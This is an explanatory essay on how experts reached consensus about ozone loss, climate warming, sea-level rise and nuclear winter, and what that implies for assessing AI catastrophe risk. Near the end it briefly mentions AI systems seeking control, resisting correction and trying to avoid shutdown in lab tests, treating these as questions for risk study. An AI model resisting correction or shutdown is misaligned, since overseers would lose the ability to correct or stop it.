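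These changes came mostly from new laboratory measurements. The models included at least 192 chemical reactions and another 48 that light sets off, and chemists were still measuring how fast many of them run. Most of the new measurements happened to lower the estimate. A small change in total ozone could also hide large changes at different altitudes. One model's 2% overall loss combined a 30% loss in the upper stratosphere with a 10% gain lower down. A paper in the appendix to the National Academies' 1982 report criticized researchers for concentrating too narrowly on the total.

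Measurements of the atmosphere did not support the theory at first. In November 1979 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated that about 2% of the ozone should already have gone, too little to detect. A background paper for a 1981 UNEP meeting collected three separate analyses of the 1970s, two from universities and one from DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs. The estimated changes were +0.8%, +1.7% and +1.0%, with margins of error between 1.2 and 2 percentage points. A loss of even 1% over the decade lay outside all three margins.

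The Academy's 1976 report supported Molina and Rowland's hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Experts accepted that the mechanism was real but disagreed about how much harm it would do. Christie (2009), in *The scientific consensus*, describes how scientists then began to take the problem less seriously, as the predicted losses shrank and no loss appeared in the data.

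### The hole over Antarctica

The accepted estimate of ozone loss was near its lowest when scientists found the largest loss anyone had seen. Joseph Farman's team at the British Antarctic Survey measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay, in Antarctica, using a Dobson spectrophotometer, a standard instrument that scientists had used since the 1920s (WMO's *Milestones in the History of Ozone* dates the first six to 1926). It measures the ozone overhead by comparing sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly.

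In 1982 Farman found ozone losses of more than 20%. According to Lambright's *NASA and the Environment* (2005), he distrusted his own data and kept measuring for two more years. NASA's satellite had recorded similar values, but its scientists assumed the instrument was wrong because they trusted models that predicted a gradual loss. Farman wrote to ask whether they had seen the same losses, and got no reply. He published his findings in May 1985. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had also measured low ozone at the Syowa station in 1982, according to a University at Albany timeline. By October 1985 the ozone level at some Antarctic sites was as much as 45% below that of the 1960s.

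No model had predicted the ozone hole. The models all treated the stratosphere as a mixture of gases, although Molina and Rowland had warned in 1974 that almost nothing was known about how chlorine reacts on the surface of particles. In the Antarctic winter, air over the pole gets cold enough for thin clouds to form. On the cloud particles, chlorine changes from harmless compounds into forms that sunlight turns into compounds that destroy ozone in spring. Averaging the Academy's four estimates would not have helped anyone foresee the hole, because all four left out this chemistry.

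Scientists had three main explanations for the hole, and each implied something different about the air inside it:

- **Chlorine:** the air should contain a lot of chlorine monoxide.
- **Wind:** air low in ozone was rising from below, so it should also carry more of the gases common near the ground.
- **The sun:** a peak in solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone, so the air should contain a lot of them.

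In 1986 Susan Solomon, a chemist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), led 13 scientists to Antarctica to find out what was causing the ozone hole. A Macmillan textbook uses her work as an example of a hypothesis that could have failed, since she might have found too little chlorine monoxide to support the idea that chlorine was destroying the ozone. Her team found plenty. It also found unusually low levels of nitrogen oxides, which counted against the solar theory. But many scientists who favored the wind explanation thought her announcement premature. Her team had taken its measurements from the ground and with balloons, so it could not show in detail that chlorine monoxide was high in the same air where ozone was low.

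In 1987, NASA flew a converted spy plane, the ER-2, 13 miles up into the part of the stratosphere over Antarctica where ozone was disappearing. An instrument built by James Anderson's group at Harvard measured chlorine monoxide from the plane, and one from NOAA measured ozone. As the plane flew into the ozone hole, chlorine monoxide rose steeply and ozone fell, and smaller changes in the two also went in opposite directions. Almost half of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared that August and September.

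The expedition cost $10 million and involved about 150 people from 19 organizations in four countries. The Chemical Manufacturers Association helped sponsor it, which made the result harder for industry to dismiss. The scientists who attributed the ozone loss to weather were also partly right, because the winds around the pole trap the cold air in which the clouds form, but they had to give up the claim that weather alone caused the loss.

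#### The Ozone Trends Panel

Scientists still disagreed about whether ozone was thinning outside Antarctica. Donald Heath, who worked on NASA's satellites, told Congress that the planet had lost 4% of its ozone in seven years. Robert Watson, who ran NASA's ozone research program, testified that the evidence did not support this. To settle the matter, Watson organized the Ozone Trends Panel, which drew on more than 100 scientists. Its members included Rowland and a scientist from DuPont.

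Most assessments review papers, but the panel's scientists also reanalyzed nearly all the original satellite and ground data. They found that researchers had misjudged how fast a plate on the satellite, which scatters sunlight into the instrument for calibration, had deteriorated in orbit. The reported global loss of about 1% a year was therefore much too large.

The ground stations showed a smaller loss than Heath had reported. Ozone rises and falls with the 11-year solar cycle and with a shift in tropical winds roughly every two years, so the panel first removed both effects. It found that ozone had still fallen by 1.7% to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986 roughly between the latitudes of Cairo and Iceland. In winter the fall was 2.3% to 6.2%, on average more than the models predicted. In 1988 the panel concluded that "the weight of evidence strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was mainly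 responsible for the ozone loss over Antarctica.

Experts arrived at that sentence 14 years after the theory, but only three years after Farman's paper. During the first 11 years, better laboratory work changed the estimates but didn't bring them closer to the ozone loss that occurred.

### How scientists identify the cause of warming

The United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 and modeled it on the Ozone Trends Panel, according to Lambright. Research on global warming was in some ways older than research on ozone loss. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, and by 1988 thermometers showed that the Earth had warmed. But the warming alone did not show what had caused it, since a brighter sun would also warm the Earth.

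Attribution is the work of finding out which causes produced an observed change and how much each contributed. It relies on the fact that different causes warm different places:

- A brighter sun warms the atmosphere from top to bottom.
- A large volcanic eruption puts reflective droplets into the stratosphere. The surface cools for a year or two, and the stratosphere warms because the droplets absorb heat.
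- Greenhouse gases trap heat near the surface, so the lower atmosphere warms. The stratosphere cools, because carbon dioxide at that height mainly helps the air lose heat to space.

Researchers run a climate model several times with only one cause changing, and record the pattern of warming and cooling that each cause would leave. Then they look for the mixture of patterns that best matches the observations:

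observed change = a × (sun pattern) + b × (volcano pattern) + c × (greenhouse pattern) + natural variation

Scientists estimate the natural variation from long model runs in which nothing outside the climate system changes. If *c* is reliably above zero, the greenhouse pattern is present in the data. If it is also close to one, the model's estimate of the size of the effect is about right.

An invented example shows why the pattern matters. Suppose a model's sun pattern is +0.5°C at the surface and +0.5°C in the stratosphere, and its greenhouse pattern is +1°C and −2°C. The surface has actually warmed by 1°C. Greenhouse gases alone could explain that warming, as could the sun alone at twice its modeled strength, or various mixtures of the two. But if the stratosphere has cooled by 1.7°C, only one mixture fits both measurements, with the sun pattern multiplied by *a* = 0.2 and the greenhouse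 pattern by *c* = 0.9. Greenhouse gases then account for 0.9°C of the surface warming and the sun for 0.1°C.

The real calculation uses many regions, heights and decades, and more causes. One of these is ozone loss, which cools the stratosphere because ozone warms the air there by absorbing sunlight. The IPCC now thinks that ozone loss was the main reason the lower stratosphere cooled between 1979 and the mid-1990s. A researcher who ignored it could wrongly attribute that cooling to greenhouse gases.

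The patterns come from climate models, which could all be missing the same thing, as the ozone models had. Two checks do not depend on the attribution calculation. First, after Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in June 1991, James Hansen's group at NASA used a climate model to predict that the world would cool by about half a degree in 1992 and then recover, and it did. Second, direct satellite measurements since 1978 show no increase in the sun's brightness that could explain the warming.

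### From "not likely for a decade" to "unequivocal"

The IPCC's conclusions about human influence grew stronger with each report:

| Year | What the IPCC concluded | How sure it was |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming fits the models' predictions but is no larger than natural variation could be | Unequivocal detection "not likely for a decade or more" |
| 1995 | There is "a discernible human influence on global climate" | "The balance of evidence suggests" it |
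| 2001 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming of the last 50 years | Likely (66–90%) |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Very likely (over 90%) |
| 2013 | Human influence was the dominant cause of that warming | Extremely likely (95–100%) |
| 2021 | Human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | "Unequivocal", stated as a fact |

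In the last step, the claim changed along with the certainty. In its 2021 report, the IPCC said that people have warmed the planet, which is a weaker claim than saying they caused most of the warming. But the report's estimates also support the stronger claim. The IPCC estimated that the surface was 1.06°C warmer in 2010–2019 than in 1850–1900, and that people had caused 1.07°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. It put the contribution of the sun and volcanoes between −0.1 and +0.1°C.

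The 1990 report is the more interesting comparison for AI. It could not yet identify a human influence on the climate, but it gave a rough estimate of how long that would take, because scientists knew how fast the warming should grow and how much the climate varies naturally. Nobody studying AI catastrophe can make a comparable estimate of how much evidence would be enough. Climate scientists also reached consensus without agreeing on everything. For decades, they disputed how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause.

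### What "very likely" and "high confidence" mean

The IPCC uses two scales, because "how probable is it?" and "how well do we know?" are different questions.

The likelihood scale turns words into ranges of probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
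| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97% probability is likely, very likely and extremely likely at once. Authors normally choose the narrowest term they can defend. (The 2001 report used separate bands, which is why "likely" stopped at 90% there.)

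The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the most confidence. In the 2007 report, "very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, "high" about 8 in 10, "medium" about 5 in 10, "low" about 2 in 10 and "very low" less than 1 in 10. The IPCC dropped these numbers in its 2010 guidance to authors because people easily mistook them for likelihoods.

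If you have tossed a coin ten thousand times and half the tosses came up heads, you can say with very high confidence that the next toss has a 50% chance of heads. You might also give a chess player you have never heard of a 50% chance of beating another, but with very low confidence, because one more fact about the players could move that number to 90%.

Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should generally give a likelihood only when they have high or very high confidence in the finding. By that standard, they would probably decline to publish a single probability of AI catastrophe, because the evidence is limited and agreement is low. The surveys of AI researchers record each person's estimate but not their confidence in it, so a 10% from someone who has studied the question for years looks the same as a guess of 10%.

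### Counting the papers that agree

Several teams have tried to measure the climate consensus by counting papers. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes examined the abstracts of 928 papers published between 1993 and 2003. She found that 75% accepted the consensus view, explicitly or implicitly, 25% took no position, and none rejected it.

In 2013 John Cook and colleagues reviewed 11,944 abstracts published from 1991 to 2011. About 66.4% took no position on whether people cause global warming, 32.6% endorsed the idea, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. The famous 97% figure is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position. In 2021 Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry drew a random sample of 3,000 from the 88,125 climate papers that had been published since 2012. They found four skeptical papers among the 2,718 that were about climate change, and estimated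 the consensus at above 99%.

Critics object mainly to the treatment of papers that don't state a position on the cause of warming. Two thirds of Cook's abstracts don't state one, so it is wrong to say that 97% of climate papers agree that humans are the cause. Lynas and his co-authors reached their highest figure by counting such papers as agreeing. The usual reply is that scientists don't restate what their readers already accept; few papers on earthquakes, for example, state that continents move.

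Cook's team also tested whether many of the abstracts that took no position came from skeptics, by asking authors to rate their own full papers. Among the 2,142 papers the authors rated, the share with no position fell from two thirds to 35.5%. Of the rest, 97.2% endorsed human-caused warming, about the same share as in the abstract ratings. This is good evidence that few of the abstracts with no position came from skeptics, although authors chose whether to respond.

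Fewer than 1% of Cook's abstracts stated that people are the main cause of warming, so the 97% measures agreement with a weaker claim than the IPCC's. A count also can't show that the papers are independent. If thousands of ozone researchers had published abstracts in 1984, most would have endorsed a small loss. Climate papers are different because the attribution studies, the satellites and the volcano test support the same conclusion. A count of AI safety papers that endorse catastrophic risk would mostly reflect who chooses to write about AI safety.

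### What made agreement possible

Ozone and warming had five things in common that helped experts agree. AI catastrophe has few of them so far:

| Condition | Ozone | Warming | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined quantity | Ozone above a site | Average surface temperature | None agreed; even "loss of control" has rival definitions |
| An instrument | Dobson spectrophotometer | Thermometers, balloons, satellites | Tests of ability, but no reliable test of lasting goals |
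| Rival explanations that predict different observations | Chlorine monoxide, rising air or nitrogen oxides | A cooling or a warming stratosphere | Rarely; both sides explain the same incidents |
| Independent replication | Two Antarctic stations, a satellite, aircraft | Several temperature records and many models | Researchers can repeat studies, but in similar artificial settings |
| Time | 14 years | 31 years from the first IPCC report | Perhaps only a few years |

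Replication persuaded at least one prominent doubter of global warming. Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, distrusted the existing temperature records, so he assembled a team to build a new one, with some funding from a foundation linked to the oil and chemicals businessman Charles Koch. In 2012 he announced that the warming was real, that earlier estimates had been about right and that people had caused almost all of it. He could test his doubts because he had access to other people's thermometer readings, but skeptics of AI catastrophe have no comparable data to reanalyze.

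The ozone precedent is relevant to AI because ozone loss was also a contested forecast for 11 years. During that time, scientists had a theory and laboratory measurements but no visible harm. AI researchers are in a similar position, though their theory is much less precise. Chemists could measure how fast chlorine destroys ozone and put the rate into a model, but no one has measured a rate at which capable AI systems acquire dangerous goals. Over eight years, estimates of ozone loss differed by at most a factor of eight, while AI researchers' survey answers were much further apart.

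Ozone scientists also did not have to wait for the harms they cared about, skin cancer and damaged crops. They agreed after measuring an earlier link in the chain, the chlorine monoxide that was destroying the ozone. AI researchers could try the same approach with the four steps from capability to failed containment. METR's time horizons already provide something like a measure of capability. For the other steps, there are incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, but no agreed way to turn them into measurements.

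Time may be the condition for agreement that AI researchers can do least about. After Farman's paper, scientists needed three years, two expeditions and a reanalysis of nearly all the data before they agreed on the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. The hole changed from one spring to the next, but the second expedition could still study the same kind of hole as the first. If AI time horizons kept growing at the rate METR estimates, they would double ten times in three years and become about a thousand times longer. An AI assessment that took three years would describe systems that companies had long since replaced.

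## How assessments have treated harms nobody has observed

Governments often need to estimate a harm before anyone can measure it. Scientists have had to tell them how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth, how fast the Antarctic ice might collapse, and how smoke from a nuclear war would affect harvests. Experts disagreed about the answer in each case.

### Climate sensitivity

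In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, at 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC raised the bottom of the range to 2°C in 2007 and put it back to 1.5°C in 2013, which made the range the same as in 1979. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

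Some of the progress before 2021 was easy to miss, because it made the meaning of the range more precise without changing the numbers. Charney's panel didn't say how probable it was that the true value lay inside its range. By 2013 the IPCC put that probability above 66%.

The top of the range was especially hard to bring down, for a mathematical reason. Doubling carbon dioxide traps roughly 4 extra watts per square meter, and the Earth warms until it sends that much more energy back to space. If each degree of warming sends out λ more watts, then:

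warming = 4 / λ

The value of λ depends on feedbacks, such as changes in clouds, that strengthen or weaken the warming. If λ is 1.33, the warming is 3°C. If scientists know λ only to within 0.4 either way, the warming could be as low as 2.3°C or as high as 4.3°C, a range that extends further above 3°C than below it.

In 2020 Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, combined three lines of evidence:

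- **Feedbacks:** satellite observations and detailed models of clouds and other processes allow researchers to estimate the parts of λ separately.
- **Warming since the 19th century:** this is good evidence against a low sensitivity but weaker evidence against a high one. Pollution particles hid some of the warming, and models show that the 20th century could have warmed only modestly even if the sensitivity were high.
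- **Past climates:** about 20,000 years ago the Earth had much larger ice sheets and less carbon dioxide. In round numbers, these changes removed 8 watts per square meter and the Earth was about 5°C colder, which implies a sensitivity of 2.5°C. If the sensitivity were 6°C, the ice age should have been about 12°C colder.

Sherwood and colleagues found that a climate sensitivity below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of the three lines of evidence, and that the ice age was strong evidence against a sensitivity above 4.5°C. Their 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9°C. Most of the improvement came from raising the low end.

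The evidence was persuasive because the three lines agreed and were largely independent. Suppose a scientist starts with a 15% chance that the sensitivity is below 2°C, and each line of evidence is three times as likely if the sensitivity is above 2°C as if it is below. One line cuts the 15% to about 6%, and three independent lines cut it to less than 1%. But the researchers used climate models to interpret all three, so an error in the models could have affected every line at once. When they allowed for shared errors, or threw out one line entirely, the 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C.

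Earlier studies had seemed to conflict partly because they defined climate sensitivity differently or vaguely, so Sherwood and colleagues also had to agree on one definition. They based it on the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Their calculation still needed subjective starting assumptions. RealClimate (2020), a blog by climate scientists, argues that this is acceptable because anyone who disagrees with an explicit assumption can change it and work out the consequences. People who argue about AI risk rarely write down their starting assumptions explicitly.

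### The ice that the 2007 report left out

The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five meters. Floating shelves at the edge of Antarctica hold back the glaciers behind them. In early 2002 a large part of the Larsen B shelf broke up in about a month, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Ice-sheet models at the time could not reproduce the collapse or the shelf's bracing effect.

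IPCC scientists knew in 2007 that their models left out something important, but they had no agreed replacement. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100, a range that excluded rapid changes in the flow of ice. Its summary for policymakers acknowledged that the ice sheets might contribute more. But the top of the range was lower than the 88 cm in the 2001 report, so a reader comparing the two could think that the danger had shrunk. For the centuries after 2100, the 2001 summary had included a figure for West Antarctica, while the 2007 summary didn't mention West Antarctica.

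In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that authors who must reach consensus tend to report the outcome they expect, and that policymakers then focus on that number and forget what it omits. According to long extracts in Grist's *Climate change*, they said that the IPCC's chapters described the uncertainties, but that the descriptions in the summaries were often cryptic or missing. They wanted the IPCC to use expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities from experts when data are insufficient. They also suggested short reports on particular dangers, perhaps by competing teams, and thought that full consensus reports might not be needed more than once a decade.

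India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) summarizes a letter to *Science* that called several statements misleading, including the claim that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The IPCC's defenders have a reasonable case, because its summary said that the projected range of sea-level rise excluded rapid ice flow, and authors who distrust every available model can't honestly pick a number from one. But a number influences readers more than a caveat does, and "18 to 59 cm" is easier to put in a building code than "larger values cannot be excluded."

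James Hansen, the NASA climate scientist, suspected that scientists also had personal reasons for caution. The glaciologist John Mercer had warned in 1978 that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen (2007) recalled that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that cautious scientists were more successful at getting research money. This is the impression of one participant, who was among the more worried scientists, but it suggests that scientists can sincerely agree and still lean toward the answer less likely to embarrass them.

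The 2021 IPCC report handled the same problem differently, by separating its projections according to how well scientists understood the processes. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* quotes the main figures. Counting only processes in which it had at least medium confidence, the IPCC projected a likely rise by 2100 of 0.32 to 0.61 m with low emissions and 0.55 to 0.90 m with higher emissions. It also published a low-likelihood, high-impact case, which assumes very high emissions and includes ice processes in which it had low confidence. The 83rd percentile in that case was 1.61 m, meaning the calculation gave a 17% chance of a larger rise.

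Although the authors had not agreed on how likely a rapid collapse was, they agreed that they couldn't rule it out and on how to present it. An engineer designing a beach car park can use the medium-confidence range, while one designing a nuclear power station on the same coast can plan for the worse case. A drawback is that people may quote 1.61 m without mentioning that it is a low-confidence figure for very high emissions.

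### How to ask experts for probabilities

Part of the evidence for the IPCC's worst case came from the kind of expert elicitation that Oppenheimer and colleagues had asked for in 2007. One of the clearest guides to the method is the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty* (2009), whose lead author was the engineer M. Granger Morgan. The usual procedure is as follows:

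1. The organizers choose experts from every relevant discipline and school of thought. They don't need a random sample, because they aren't estimating an average opinion. One dissenter may be right and everyone else wrong.
2. They spend months writing and testing the questions, until every expert understands each quantity in the same way.
3. They promise to publish the experts' names but not who gave which answer, so that nobody has to defend an extreme number to colleagues.
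4. An interviewer meets each expert, usually in the expert's office, and asks first for the highest and lowest possible values. People who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.
5. The interviewer suggests a value beyond the expert's limit and asks how it could come about. An expert who can explain it then considers widening the range.
6. The interviewer asks for the rest of the distribution, such as the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below.
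7. In many studies, the experts then see everyone's answers and may revise their own, but nobody presses them to agree.

Step 5 matters most, because experts are usually overconfident and warning them about it does little good. It is also the step that a survey can't include, because nobody is there to ask a machine-learning researcher who types 5% into an online form how the probability could be 50%.

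Morgan and the physicist David Keith used this method in 1995 to interview 16 leading US climate scientists. Fifteen gave broadly similar values for climate sensitivity, and one gave a far lower value. The experts disagreed much more about how warming would change the temperature difference between the poles and the equator, including whether it would grow or shrink. Scientists had discussed climate sensitivity for years, and the experts may have agreed on it partly because they all knew the famous range of 1.5 to 4.5°C.

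Later interviews with experts show that a group's published range can be narrower than the ranges its members would give alone. In 2005 Morgan's team asked 24 experts how much pollution particles cool the planet. The 2007 IPCC report then gave its own 90% range. Thirteen of the experts had put the lower end of their range below the IPCC's, and seven had put the upper end above the IPCC's. Pooling knowledge can sometimes justify a narrower range than any member of a panel could alone, but the IPCC had warned its own authors that groups tend to converge on a value and become overconfident in it.

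### Weighting experts by test questions

Once the organizers have the answers, they must decide how to handle the disagreement. They could average everyone equally, but some experts are much better than others at judging their own uncertainty. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests this ability by asking each expert "seed" questions from the field, whose answers the organizers know or can find out but the expert doesn't know.

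For each seed question, the expert gives three values, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth is lower. These values create four bands. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about 5% of the true answers in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. If *N* is the number of questions, *s* the share of true answers that fell in a band and *p* the share that should have, the mismatch is:

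D = 2N × the sum over the four bands of s × ln(s/p)

The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would have a *D* at least this large by chance. A second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges, because a forecast that a glacier will lose between none and all of its ice is always correct but useless. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores.

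Here are three invented experts who each answered ten seed questions:

| Expert | True answers in each band | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 69% |
| Ben | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Carla | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 11% |

Ben gave narrow ranges, and four of the ten true answers fell outside them, when he should have expected one. Carla's ranges were so wide that they held every answer. If Ana then puts the chance that melting ice sheets will raise the sea by more than a meter this century at 10%, Ben at 1% and Carla at 40%, the equal average is 17% and the weighted average is about 11.5%. Had Ben missed eight of the ten, his accuracy score would have been about 0.000005, and Cooke's method usually gives no weight to anyone so badly calibrated.

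Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, applied this method to Greenland and Antarctica. In 2018 they brought together 22 experts in two-day workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain. The experts estimated how much snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea would each contribute under two temperature scenarios. These are the weighted results for 2100:

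| Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets | 5% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Adding glaciers and the expansion of warmer seawater gave a 5% chance that total sea-level rise would exceed two meters in the hotter scenario. The experts' ranges were wider than those in a similar elicitation a few years earlier, even though models had improved a great deal. Researchers had identified new ways ice might collapse but didn't yet know how important they were.

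The team also asked whether bad outcomes would occur together. If two independent processes each have a 5% chance of reaching an extreme value, the chance that both do is 0.25%. If one reaching its extreme raises the other's chance to 40%, the chance of both is 2%, eight times as high. Allowing for these connections raised the sea-level estimates by roughly 15%. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe should also allow for connections between its four steps.

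Specialists dispute how much it helps to weight experts by their performance. *Structured expert judgment* (Curry, 2015) lists findings that performance-based weights generally beat equal ones, and that a low score may show only that a scientist is unused to putting numbers on uncertainty. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program reports that some decision scientists are unconvinced that such weighting helps. It also advises against combining experts' judgments when schools of thought barely overlap, because an average hides the disagreement a government most needs to see. The concerned and skeptical groups in the 2023 AI study are an example.

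Millner, Calel and colleagues, in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty*, treat the idea that probabilities can represent what an expert knows as an assumption that needs testing. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, complains instead that people often invoke "deep uncertainty" as a reason not to quantify anything.

#### Why AI catastrophe offers few good test questions

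A useful seed question must have an answer the experts don't already know, and skill at answering it must indicate skill at the question that matters. An ice expert uses much the same knowledge to judge a glacier's past changes as to judge its future. With AI, the second condition fails. Researchers could easily write seed questions about next month's benchmark scores, but these test judgment of AI's capabilities, not of its goals or of people's ability to correct and contain it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk.

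Better seed questions might come from safety tests that laboratories have run but not yet published. An organizer could ask how often a given model tried to avoid being shut down in one of these tests, then compare each expert's range with the result. These questions would be closer to the disputed steps, but the tests are artificial. Experts who understand laboratory tests would score better, and they may not be the ones who understand how an AI behaves when it has real power.

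Cooke's method also works best for quantities. A person asked whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 gives one probability, and no set of ten questions about quantities directly checks it. For yes-or-no questions, Morgan and his co-authors suggest also asking experts how far new information might move their answer, which an AI survey could easily do.

Expert elicitation doesn't create new evidence, and Morgan insists in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that it is not a cheap substitute for doing the science. It can show a government what experts believe and how sure they are, but if all of them have overlooked the same thing, as the ozone modelers did, good interviews won't reveal it.

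### Nuclear winter

Nobody has observed a nuclear winter or can safely test for one. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations of the effects of a nuclear war that set fire to cities. They found that smoke would spread around the Northern Hemisphere and block most of the sunlight, and in many of their scenarios temperatures on land fell to between −15 and −25°C. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds or oceans to bring heat from elsewhere. Models that included winds and oceans soon showed less cooling, though still enough to ruin harvests.

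The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment, an international body, published its assessment of nuclear war in 1985 after consulting about 300 scientists from more than 30 countries. They agreed that smoke from burning cities could cool the land and disrupt farming, and that hunger could kill more people than the explosions, including people in countries outside the war. They gave a wide range for the cooling because it depended on the season and the amount of smoke.

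Most of the later dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere, where there is almost no rain to wash it out and it can stay for years. In the lower atmosphere, rain removes soot within days or weeks. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues modeled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons. They assumed 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and found the world would cool by more than 1°C for several years. In 2018 Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires themselves and estimated that only about 0.2 million tonnes would reach that height, so they expected little cooling. Robock's group replied that Reisner had simulated an area with much less to burn than a dense South Asian city.

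By comparison, the climate part of the problem has caused little trouble. When Joshua Coupe and colleagues put the same 150 million tonnes of soot into two different climate models in 2019, both produced a nuclear winter. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* also cites satellite measurements showing that smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 heated up in sunlight and rose far into the stratosphere. These measurements support the claim that soot can lift itself, but not any particular figure for a burning city.

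The latest assessment is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered. The committee proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It did no modeling of its own and didn't connect the scenarios to particular outcomes, so the report doesn't estimate how much a 150-warhead war would cool the world. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) describes scientists as divided on the question.

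The committee was much clearer about where the uncertainty comes from. Scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, but they know much less about which targets an attacker would choose, how modern cities would burn and how societies would react. These uncertainties also compound. For example, researchers might know the fuel in a city, the share of it that turns to soot and the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere each to within a factor of three. The product of the three would then be uncertain by a factor of about 7 if the errors are independent, and 27 if they all go the same way.

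The committee therefore recommended projects in which many teams run the same scenarios and compare results, as climate modelers do. It also noted that the subjects that matter most for policy and prevention are the most uncertain. More than 40 years after Turco's paper, experts still disagree about the size of the effect for any given war. These assessments also don't estimate how likely a nuclear war is.

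### Which parts experts agreed on

| Harm | Agreed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Warming from doubled carbon dioxide | The mechanism, the direction and, since 2021, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C | How likely a value well above 4°C is |
| Collapse of Antarctic ice | Warming can destabilize the ice and raise the sea | How fast, and with what probability |
| Nuclear winter | Enough soot in the stratosphere would cool the surface and damage farming | How much soot a given war would produce, and how likely the war is |

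In all three cases, experts agreed on the mechanism and direction long before they agreed on the size. Climate sensitivity is the only case where they have narrowed the range of estimates much. That took 42 years, and they could use evidence from a past ice age.

Scientists found the mechanisms easier to agree on because they could check each link separately. They could measure how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and watch glaciers speed up after an ice shelf broke away. For AI, experts dispute the mechanism itself. LeCun gives a lower probability than Hinton that AI systems will come to seek control, and he also rejects Hinton's reasons for expecting it. Experts who can't agree on why a harm would happen will find it even harder to agree on its size.

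Assessments of nuclear winter described what would follow if a war happened, so people who disagreed about the chance of war could sign the same report. AI experts could likewise ask what would follow if a system more capable than its overseers resisted correction, including how quickly people would notice, which other systems it could reach and whether anyone could still shut it down. Cybersecurity specialists and power grid engineers could answer some of these questions with evidence they already have. The answers would not show how likely such a system is, which is what Hinton and LeCun mainly disagree about.

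## How international AI assessments report the disagreement

Hinton thinks that a 10% chance of human extinction from AI is not unreasonable, and Narayanan thinks such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Both are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor is one of its writers. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, therefore had to tell governments about a disagreement among its contributors. He also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has to document disagreements as well as consensus.

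### Who has the last word

Governments started both assessments, but they don't approve the text of either.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for it | The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
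| Whom governments choose | 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominate one adviser | The General Assembly appoints all 40 members |
| Who writes | A separate team of more than 30, led by the chair | The members |
| Who has the last word | The chair | The panel |
| What a contributor's name implies | Participation; the text need not represent anyone's views | Broad agreement, though not with every point |
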